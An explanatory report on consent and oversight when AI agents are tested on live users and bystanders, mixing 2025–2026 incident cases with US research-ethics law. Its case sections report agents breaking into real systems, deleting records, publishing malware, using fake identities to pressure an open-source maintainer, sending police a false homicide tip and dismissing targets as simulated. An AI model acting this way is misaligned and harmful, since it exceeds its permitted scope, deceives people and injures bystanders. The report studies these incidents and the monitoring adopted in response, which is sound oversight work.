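# Consent and oversight for testing AI agents on live users and the public

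## What does it mean to test an AI agent on the public?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, filling in forms or running software, to carry out a task for someone. Developers test agents in closed environments, but also on live websites, paying customers and working telephone lines. A live test is any test in which an agent's actions reach real people or systems, whether the organisers call it an evaluation, a pilot, a preview or a rollout. Some of these people have volunteered, but many have not, and some never learn that a test took place. Rules on medical research, website experiments and driverless cars offer possible models for overseeing live tests, though they were not written with agents in mind.

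### From answers to actions

An AI agent carries out tasks that a chatbot only advises on. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, gives the example of booking a flight. A chatbot suggests routes and leaves the rest to the traveller, while an agent finds the cheapest flight, books the ticket, enters the passport details and emails the boarding pass.

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act has none, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, because its drafters defined AI systems in general and by function so that they would not have to revise the text whenever designs changed. For their survey of 30 widely used products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required that a system work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with new or vaguely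 worded tasks. The last requirement would exclude a system that only books restaurant tables. That exclusion matters little for questions of consent, because the restaurant gets the same phone call whether or not the system counts as an agent.

How the harm happens does matter. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas an agent can cause it directly. Someone using a chatbot usually has a chance to notice that the answer is wrong before anything happens. An agent may already have sent the message or cancelled the reservation by the time anyone notices a mistake.

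An AI agent can affect people other than the one who instructed it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent as having four parts: a model, the software around it (memory, tools, login credentials), the environment it operates in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The paper deliberately excludes affected people from the fourth part. They can suffer consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own ways to be notified, challenge an action and obtain a remedy. Such people are bystanders, meaning people or organisations affected by an agent that they neither use nor agreed to deal with.

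Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company may have a complete technical record of the cancellation, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. Of the 63 papers and documents about agents that they audited, 37 clearly showed how to monitor the system's activity, but only one clearly showed how anybody could contest an action. The audit covered only public documents, chosen for their technical detail, so it may have missed some developers' complaint procedures.

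### Four kinds of live test

In an evaluation connected to the real internet, the organisers set the agent tasks to measure what it can do. There are no customers, and any outsider the agent affects is a bystander. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* covers one government evaluation in which agents attacked real people and organisations.

Researchers also run experiments, which aim more to produce general knowledge than to evaluate one product. They may recruit participants or study people who do not know they are being studied. One reason to experiment outside the laboratory, according to *Agents of Chaos*, is that existing safety evaluations are often too constrained, hard to relate to real deployments, and seldom tried in "messy, socially embedded settings". An agent that performs well alone in a simulated inbox may behave quite differently among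 colleagues who interrupt, joke and contradict one another.

In a limited preview, a company offers an unfinished agent to people who ask for it. These users know that the agent is new and may fail, and some want it for that reason.

The remaining kind of test takes place among ordinary users. A staged rollout releases a system to a small group first and widens access as results come in. An A/B test randomly gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because chance decides who gets which version, the company can attribute a difference in behaviour to the change it made rather than to the kind of people who chose each version. A company can combine the two methods by giving a new agent to a random 1% of its customers, comparing them with the other 99%, and then deciding whether to expand to 5%.

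### Why testing and release run together

Software that changes every few weeks rarely has a clear date when testing stopped and sale began, as a conventional product usually does. In February 2026 Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The default reasoning effort was set to high, so the model worked longer on a problem before producing a result. Users reported that it sometimes ran for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and Anthropic changed the default. Those customers were using a released product, but the company was learning from their use and changing the agent in response, which is much of what a trial involves.

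The overlap also has a technical cause. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that tests before deployment cannot account for everything that happens afterwards, because users and the firms that supply an agent may retrain it, connect it to other tools or build software around it that makes it better at pursuing goals. Some failures will therefore appear only once the agent is in use.

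The terms used to describe an agent's release are ambiguous. Chan and colleagues count an agent as deployed once it is in use, even if the only users are selected customers or the developer's own staff. Staufer and colleagues limited their survey to publicly accessible products and left out limited pre-releases. A preview offered to selected customers would therefore count as deployed for Chan and colleagues but not as a public product for Staufer and colleagues. Joshi suspects that companies benefit from this ambiguity. Some release agents as "research previews" or "prototypes" while building advanced capabilities into their premium subscriptions, which seems to let them profit from early release and avoid accountability when something goes wrong.

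At least one regulator now assumes that an agent's development continues after launch. Meta launched Muse, its consumer agent, in the UK in November 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, obtained a commitment to voluntary monitoring and reporting. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the purpose is to scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback "as it is developing".

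The definition of a live test depends on where the agent's actions take effect, not on what the company calls the activity, because a company could easily escape a rule that relied on its own label. The definition could cover almost any update to a released agent if the company watches the results and uses them to decide what to change or which users to admit next. Whether all these updates need the same oversight is a separate question.

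### Consent and review

The older rules on who may experiment on whom came from medicine. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces them to Nazi medical experiments and to the Tuskegee study, a four-decade syphilis study by the US Public Health Service that caused public outrage. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979 set out frameworks for research on human subjects in response.

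Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after being told what will happen and what the risks are. It requires that the researcher can reach the person beforehand and that the person is free to say no. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. Because the board is outside the research team, its review gives people protection that does not depend entirely on their own consent.

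The article objects that social media and, increasingly, generative AI involve constant experiments on people without institutional checks of this kind. It adds that people have grown used to these experiments after two decades of large-scale testing. That may well be true of users, but it is less clear that someone who answers the phone in a restaurant has grown used to them.

### Volunteers, enrolled users and bystanders

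Volunteers have the strongest position because they have been told that the agent is experimental, can decline to join, and can leave later. They may also have some control during a task. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' survey, 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and several ask for approval before risky steps such as payments. These controls do not always work. Joshi describes a user who asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find a nearby grocery store with the cheapest eggs. It bought a dozen, for $31 in total, without approval, although OpenAI had given assurances that the agent would ask for confirmation. A volunteer who agrees to try an agent accepts some risk of error, but perhaps not the risk that a safeguard they relied on when agreeing will fail.

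Ordinary customers in a rollout or an A/B test know that they are using the product, but they often do not know that their version differs from their neighbour's or that the company is comparing the two. In April 2026, some people noticed that Claude Code had vanished from the list of features in Anthropic's Pro subscription, while other pages still included it. The company's head of growth confirmed an experiment on roughly 2% of new Pro users only after the confusion had spread, according to ITdaily's *Anthropic tests removing Claude Code from Pro subscription*. The test concerned what customers could buy and did not change how the agent behaved towards third parties, but it shows how people can learn from inconsistent web pages that they are in an experiment. These customers can refuse the product, but to keep it and refuse the test, they would have to know about the test and have a setting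 that turns it off.

Bystanders have accepted no terms of service, and what they are told depends on the company. Google's calling agent, for example, phones shops and restaurants for people who use its search engine. Unlike the people who answer, these users take several steps before the calls begin. They select the option to have Google check local stock, answer a few questions about the product and choose to receive the summary by text or email (Google, 2025). They must also confirm that Google may call businesses and share the details of the request, Search Engine Journal reports.

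A business that gets one of these calls can say "Please stop calling my business" or turn the calls off in its online profile. Google says on a help page that it monitors and records the conversations for quality assurance. In Google's sample script for a related service, which phones businesses to check their opening hours, the voice says that it is automated and that "this call is recorded to help improve Google services". Whoever answers therefore supplies material for improving the product, with about one sentence of notice. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) found that the setting was already on for both old and new businesses, so owners who did not want the calls had to opt out.

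This case is fairly good for its kind. The caller in the script gives its name, and Google limits repeat calls, avoids calling at unsocial hours and offers an opt-out. But the opt-out covers only Google, so a restaurant that wants no calls from any company's agent has to refuse each company separately.

In other settings, bystanders may not be told that they are dealing with an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 products and, for 21 of them, found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. The survey covered public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test behaviour, so some of those agents may disclose it anyway. On the web, six products identify themselves to sites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from residential or local addresses, so their traffic resembles a human visitor's. A website's owner can post a robots.txt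 file, the standard way to tell automated programs which pages to avoid, but agents acting for a user often ignore it. The owner typically has no relationship with the developer and no way to negotiate one. An owner who mistakes an agent for a human customer also does not know that there is an agent to refuse.

Data protection law gives bystanders some standing. Before Muse launched, the ICO told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how the product uses their personal data. That duty is limited to personal information and does not settle whether a company may use people's time for a trial.

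### The booking agent

Suppose a company with a million users releases a booking agent to 1% of them, or 10,000 people, for a first stage of two weeks. The agent reserves tables, arranges repairs and makes appointments, and for each user it contacts three businesses or strangers a day. That makes 30,000 contacts a day, or 420,000 over the two weeks, with people who, unlike the users, did not click "agree".

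The figures are illustrative, but the product is realistic. Besides Google's service, there is Muse, which has been able to phone American businesses for paying subscribers since November 2026 (Loosemore, 2026, *AI Agents Hit The Phones*).

Each user accounts for 42 contacts in the two weeks, so a 1% test that looks cautious to the company affects the public much more than the number of users suggests. Some of the 420,000 contacts go to the same people. A popular restaurant might take dozens of the calls and a plumber in a small town none. The 1% limit applies only to users, so it doesn't cap the number of calls any one business receives. If the company chose its first 10,000 users from a single city, the same number of calls would go to far fewer recipients.

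Most of these contacts would presumably be harmless, and many would bring a business a customer. But even a harmless one takes a minute of somebody's attention, and at that rate 420,000 contacts take up 7,000 hours of other people's time. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* argues that when agents put small questions to people such as nurses, the harm comes from the accumulation of requests and falls on bystanders who never agreed to take part.

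If one contact in a thousand goes wrong, say because the agent reserves a table for the wrong evening, the stage also produces 420 mistakes. The user who arrives to find no table can complain to the company that supplied the agent. But the restaurant that held an empty table the night before may assume the customer just didn't show up, and then the company won't learn of the restaurant's loss before deciding whether to widen the release.

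## Who has been affected by agent tests without agreeing to them?

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents under test or in private use reached bystanders including volunteer programmers, a police department, a security company and people who received unsolicited emails. None of them had agreed to take part. Most public information about these cases comes from the organisations that ran the tests, and some of the bystanders noticed nothing until the tester contacted them.

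### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that measures what advanced models can do, including whether attackers could misuse them. In July 2026 it ran 122 trials of a security exercise in which agents built on seven models had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 of those trials, that agents took outside the exercise on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

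AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, an instruction that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

In the most serious run, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project, whose software anyone may use and inspect. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in a sealed environment built for that purpose.

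These bystanders were doing security work for an experiment they didn't know existed. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which here means that of the bystanders.

The agent took its first unsanctioned action on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The evaluation itself had no dedicated live monitoring. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before publishing its report on 4 August, so GitHub found out at most ten days after the first action. The two then worked together to remove what the agent had left on the site and to notify the users it had dealt with.

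Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a follow-up published on 23 October, counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as having affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Anthropic's assessment, open internet access used to be standard in AISI's security tests. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

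On the same day, AISI published its own study of why the agent had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran the model through it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

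An instruction not to affect real people protects bystanders only if the agent applies it to the people it encounters. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that the test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Organisations entered during developers' tests

On 21 July, a week before AISI's alert, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems that run Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

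Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, a Claude model entered the systems of a real organisation. All three occurred during security exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access on, and neither company knew.

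In the incident Anthropic considered the most serious, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic added in a September assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people whose data was in that database were also bystanders, affected through the company, and a tester that notifies the company has not notified them.

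In another incident, the agent affected organisations it had never looked for. It published harmful software in a public registry, where the package stayed up for about an hour and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the agent then entered more of that company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Anthropic counts one affected organisation in that incident, which is a sensible way to count break-ins but leaves out everyone whose systems the agent only probed.

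The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and sent notice to the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything, and on 30 July it was still trying to contact the third.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to review the incidents. The runs included a break-in from January 2026, so whoever was affected had gone at least six months without hearing about it from Anthropic. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

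The explanation changed as well. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, which had been given false information about where it was. An organisation that received this account would have been told, in effect, that a connection had been set up wrongly. By 9 September, six weeks later, Anthropic had concluded that the models' conduct was part of the problem, because they had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had acted recklessly. Anthropic says it based the early claim on a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose quickly, and a slower, more accurate first notice would also have had drawbacks.

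Some of the changes came before that reassessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused its security evaluations and installed a monitor that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when an agent tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It also asked outside testers working with less restricted models to do the following:

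- run security evaluations without internet access by default;
- state the limits of the exercise as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false;
- confirm beforehand that the task can be solved;
- monitor each run continuously and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

These practices should make such incidents rarer. They set no deadline for telling an outsider when one happens anyway.

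### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic reported a broader group of cases, from evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had restricted, or got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic says it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

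The company did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders have little way to check the company's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

One case is known in more detail because the Philadelphia Police Department spoke about it publicly. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model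 from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

In this test, the organisers deliberately sent an agent to real websites, whereas the security exercises had fictional targets and their agents were never supposed to deal with outsiders. The organisers chose the sites at random, so they could not have asked the owners first or known which forms the agent would find.

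Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police then searched their records and found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

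The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement carried in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The complaint seems fair even though nobody acted on the tip. A spam filter unrelated to the test kept an invented witness out of a homicide investigation. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent almost twelve weeks following it up before anyone told them where it came from.

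Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The August practices had made isolation the default only for security evaluations. The company also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Cases outside the laboratories

Nonprofits, as well as developers and governments, can test agents. The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives a group of agents their own computers and email accounts and lets anyone watch them pursue open-ended goals. Within two weeks in autumn 2025, its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and many of the emails contained errors. On Christmas Day, an agent whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent a thank-you message to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming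 language. Pike objected angrily in public, and the organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

Recipients learned of the experiment as soon as the agents' emails reached their inboxes, but by then they were already part of it. One polite email does very little damage, but the organisers found out what strangers thought of the practice only after the agents had written to hundreds of them.

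In February 2026 an agent run by a private individual proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh saw the attack at once but didn't know who was responsible for it. Days later the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment.

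Shambaugh did not know the name of the agent's operator, whereas AISI and Anthropic could be found, questioned and criticised. The operator also had no institution to which anyone could complain, unlike the University of Zurich researchers who had tested AI-written arguments on unwitting Reddit users.

### How long bystanders waited

The table compares the cases by who noticed the agent's actions and how long the people affected waited for an explanation.

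| Test | Bystanders | Who noticed | Wait before the tester told them | What the tester changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | A maintainer, who refused the code; AISI's security staff | Ten days at most for GitHub | Staff must justify internet access; live monitoring |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April 2026 | Three organisations, and the owners of other systems that ran the harmful software | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | About three months or more for the earliest | Blocking monitor; stricter practices for outside testers |
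| Anthropic, January 2026 | Outside organisations | Anthropic, in August | At least six months | Search of 481 million transcripts |
| Anthropic, 18 July 2026 | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, in its logs | 81 days | No live internet access in internal evaluations |
| AI Village, late 2025 | Programmers, charities, journalists | The recipients | None, since the email itself reached them | Agents told not to send unsolicited email |
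| Private agent, February 2026 | A matplotlib maintainer | The maintainer | Days, and the operator stayed anonymous | Unclear |

People affected by a test wait first for the tester to notice what happened and then for the tester to tell them. In Philadelphia, noticing took 72 days and notification took another nine. For the break-ins that Anthropic found in July, noticing took around three months in the earliest case and notification took three days. Almost all of the delay therefore came from testers not noticing. Requiring testers to notify bystanders within, say, two days of discovery would have shortened the Philadelphia wait by only a week, whereas reading the logs on the day of the test would have shortened it by more than two months.

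Bystanders cannot easily make up for a tester's slowness, because they may have little or no evidence of a problem. The maintainers had a suspicious proposal, Pike had an email, and the police had one more message in a spam folder. The two companies that Anthropic reached in July had seen nothing.

### Why the cases give no rate of harm

These figures do not give a single probability. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, or about one in 12. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, although some of the same models were involved in both.

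Most of that gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI counted any action outside the scope of one difficult exercise, in which every agent had open internet access. Anthropic counted only unauthorised entry to real systems, across a large collection of runs in which internet access was possible. Even within AISI's exercise, the rate varied widely by model. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

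The table also includes only cases that somebody found and disclosed. The January break-in was missing from the first count because the search missed it. The false tip came to light nearly three weeks after Anthropic published the results of its much larger search. A developer that never looks through its logs will have no incidents to report, so Anthropic is prominent in the table partly because it searched and published the results. The table therefore doesn't rank companies by how dangerous their tests are.

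The known cases also lean towards dramatic events. A break-in or a false murder tip gets reported, but a booking agent's mistake that leaves a restaurant with an empty table probably never will be. The known cases could therefore overstate how severely a typical bystander is affected while understating how many bystanders there are.

### The testers' case

AISI and Anthropic both argue that the damage was limited and the conditions were unusual. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Its agents ran without the filters used on released models, on an exercise that rewarded persistence, and a misconfigured prompt sometimes made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. Anthropic later tested its safeguards against the break-ins and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

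They also argue that testing is meant to find this behaviour. UK AISI calls it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", so that developers can deal with it before more capable models are in wide use. Without the exercise, the first maintainer to encounter such an agent might have faced one run by a criminal.

Another argument for realistic tests comes from Anthropic's attempt to reproduce its worst incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower figure to the real world. If agents behave differently when they think their surroundings are fake, tests in a sealed laboratory will miss some important behavior. Anthropic told Axios that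 the AISI incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

The claim of little harm fits the police tip and the rejected code reasonably well, but it fits less well where an agent deleted a company's records or took a security firm's credentials, incidents that Anthropic itself later described as serious. It also leaves out the time people had to spend inspecting the code, answering the messages and checking their systems afterwards.

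The purpose of testing justifies running dangerous exercises, but it does not show that strangers had to be within reach of them. AISI already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations, and it is now adding them to this kind while aiming to keep the exercises realistic. It learned only by accident how an agent would treat a real maintainer. To study this deliberately, AISI would have had to state in its plan who the maintainer would be and whether anyone would ask for their consent.

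## When does research ethics law require review and consent?

In the United States, research ethics law requires review and consent mainly when the federal government conducts, funds or regulates the research. Most companies test agents with their own money, so they need neither. Even a study the law covers can leave bystanders unprotected, because the law deals mostly with the people researchers study and much less with others the study affects.

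### The Belmont principles

In 1974 Congress created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The commission named three in *The Belmont Report* (1979): respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

Respect for persons means letting people make their own choices and protecting those who cannot fully do so. In practice it requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission thought research subjects might want to know considerably more than patients do, because they volunteer for a risk that their own care does not require. The notice in Google's sample telephone script mentions no risks, so it would probably not satisfy such a volunteer.

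Researchers sometimes have to withhold information, because people who know what a study is looking for may behave differently. The commission accepted this only if withholding was necessary, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and the researchers planned to debrief the subjects where appropriate. It also told researchers not to confuse disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

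Beneficence is a duty to avoid harm, and to increase the possible benefits of research while reducing its possible harms. Researchers and review committees must therefore compare risks with benefits systematically and ask whether the work needs human subjects. AISI and Anthropic faced a similar question, whether their agents needed open internet access, only after the agents had reached outsiders.

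Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It requires researchers to select subjects fairly, not because they are easy to reach or manipulate. A booking agent raises a mild justice problem, since its users get the convenience while restaurant staff spend time on the calls.

The commission also had to say which activities need review. It described medical practice as trying to help a particular patient by means that can reasonably be expected to work, and research as trying to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. A procedure does not count as research just because it is new. Where practice and research overlap, the commission wanted review "if there is any element of research in an activity". Taken literally, that would cover a great many product tests. But in a footnote the commission declined to set policy for social experiments, whose problems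 it thought might differ substantially from those of medicine, and left them to a successor body.

### The questions a board asks

The Common Rule (*Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations) gives these principles legal force. A board applies it by working through a series of questions, and the answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

The board first decides whether the activity is research. The law defines research as a systematic investigation, which may include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes activities such as journalism, public health surveillance, information gathering for criminal investigations, and operations an agency has authorised for intelligence, defence or other national security purposes.

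If the activity is research, the board asks whether it involves a human subject. That means a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research, and interaction includes communication between investigator and subject. Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a genome sequence without a name or address attached does not meet that test, so the rule does not cover research on it.

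The definition does not mention software that talks to people on an investigator's behalf. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* applies to studies in which AI interacts with participants or manipulates their environment. The university's board appears to treat an agent's contacts much like a researcher's own, which seems right because a research team should not be able to avoid review by having software contact people.

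The rule covers an institution's research if a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates it. When the departments revised the rule, they considered extending it to clinical trials without federal funding but decided not to, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

Some covered studies are exempt. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour are exempt if researchers record no identities, or if disclosure of the responses could not reasonably harm anyone. Brief and harmless "benign behavioral interventions", such as an online game, are also exempt if the participants are adults who agree beforehand. If the study deceives them about its purpose, they must have agreed in advance to be misled. Much research on existing records is exempt too, for example when the records are public.

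If a study is not exempt, the board assesses its risk. Risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. A single experienced reviewer can approve a minimal-risk study if its category is on a federal list. Other studies go to the full board, which has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution.

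This standard applies to each individual, so it does little to limit a test's total burden. A study that takes one minute from each of 420,000 people can meet it as easily as a study that takes one minute from each of ten people.

The remaining question is whether the researchers may proceed without asking the subjects. A waiver of consent is an ethics board's permission to do so. Under section 46.116(f), the board must find and document that all of these conditions hold:

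- The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable private information or biological specimens, the researchers could not practicably use them in a form that hides people's identities.
- Going without consent will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects or their legal representatives will receive further relevant information afterwards.

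Without waiving consent entirely, a board can also shorten what researchers must tell people or, when the risk is minimal, accept spoken agreement in place of a signed form. These options make a full waiver harder to justify for an agent that telephones people, because people on a call can say whether they agree to take part.

### Why most company tests fall outside

The Common Rule doesn't cover most companies' research because the federal government doesn't fund it. A developer that pays for its own test of a booking or coding agent has no obligations under the rule unless a federal agency regulates that research on some other ground. The main exception is medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires ethics review for trials of drugs and medical devices even when a company pays for them.

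Companies can also argue that improving a product is not research, since the legal definition depends on what an investigation was designed to find out. For example, an A/B test might show that one version of an agent books the wrong evening less often than another. The company can use that result to decide which version to ship, but it may add nothing to general knowledge about agents.

The argument is weaker for a broader evaluation. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on protecting research subjects, considered a similar claim about collecting data to train or validate an algorithm. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), it accepted the claim for an algorithm that will only ever run on the original data. If the developer means to use the tool on other people or on data not yet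 collected, the committee thought the work resembled developing a diagnostic test and should have the same degree of oversight. Developers of general-purpose agents do mean to use them on other people.

The committee's advice is not binding, though, and does not remove the funding limit. The definition may also give companies a reason to keep their results private, because a developer that designs its tests to produce public findings about agents looks more like a researcher than one that publishes nothing, even though the people tested may benefit more from the published work.

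### Why bystanders can fall outside a covered study

Many bystanders are organisations, such as restaurants, charities and police departments, rather than living individuals. The Common Rule does not protect organisations as such, although it may protect the people who work for them.

A person can also be affected by a study without being its subject. Suppose a university with a federal grant had run the test that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The investigators would have collected information about the model and had no plan to study detectives or grieving families, so a board could reasonably have concluded that the study had no human subjects.

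SACHRP's advice narrows this gap a little. The committee considered researchers who collect photographs of faces from websites to study faces in general, and who might say that the pictures are not "about" anyone in particular. It did not think the rule's drafters had intended such a test. By the same reasoning, a person who answers an agent's telephone call might be a subject if the conversation is private and the recording identifiable, even if the investigators care only about the agent's half. A bystander whose words nobody keeps or analyses would still not be a subject.

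The approval criteria barely cover bystanders either. The board must find that risks to subjects are as small as sound research design allows, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It does not have to make an equivalent finding for anyone else. The rule does require prompt reporting of unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", but only after something has gone wrong.

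Another provision requires investigators to get approval before they add human subjects to research that began without them. This works when people decide to add the subjects, but at AISI the agent itself brought in the open-source maintainer.

### Emergency research without consent

In the United States, the FDA allows some emergency medicine trials when researchers cannot ask for consent, even if the risk may be far more than minimal. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls this "a narrow exception". A trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest, for example, needs patients who are unconscious and may die before anyone finds a relative.

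Section 50.24 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, sets out the conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial must be necessary to learn what works. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, the treatment must begin before a legal representative could feasibly consent, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. The research must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other earlier studies, and its risks must be reasonable given their condition and the usual treatment. The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, and a physician who has no part in the trial must agree with the board.

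Investigators must still seek consent where they can. They must define how long the treatment could still work and try to reach a legal representative within that time. If they cannot reach one, they must try to contact a family member and ask whether that person objects. The board approves a consent form and procedure in advance for cases where there is time to use them.

The public has a role as well. The investigators must do the following:

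- consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its subjects will come;
- tell those communities about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial starts;
- publish the results afterwards, including the demographic make-up of the people studied;
- set up an independent committee to monitor the data.

Each patient, or a representative or relative, must be told as soon as feasible that the patient is in the trial, and may end the patient's participation without penalty. If a board refuses to approve the trial, the company or institution behind it must promptly tell the FDA and any other board considering a substantially equivalent trial. This makes it harder to try one board after another without disclosing earlier refusals.

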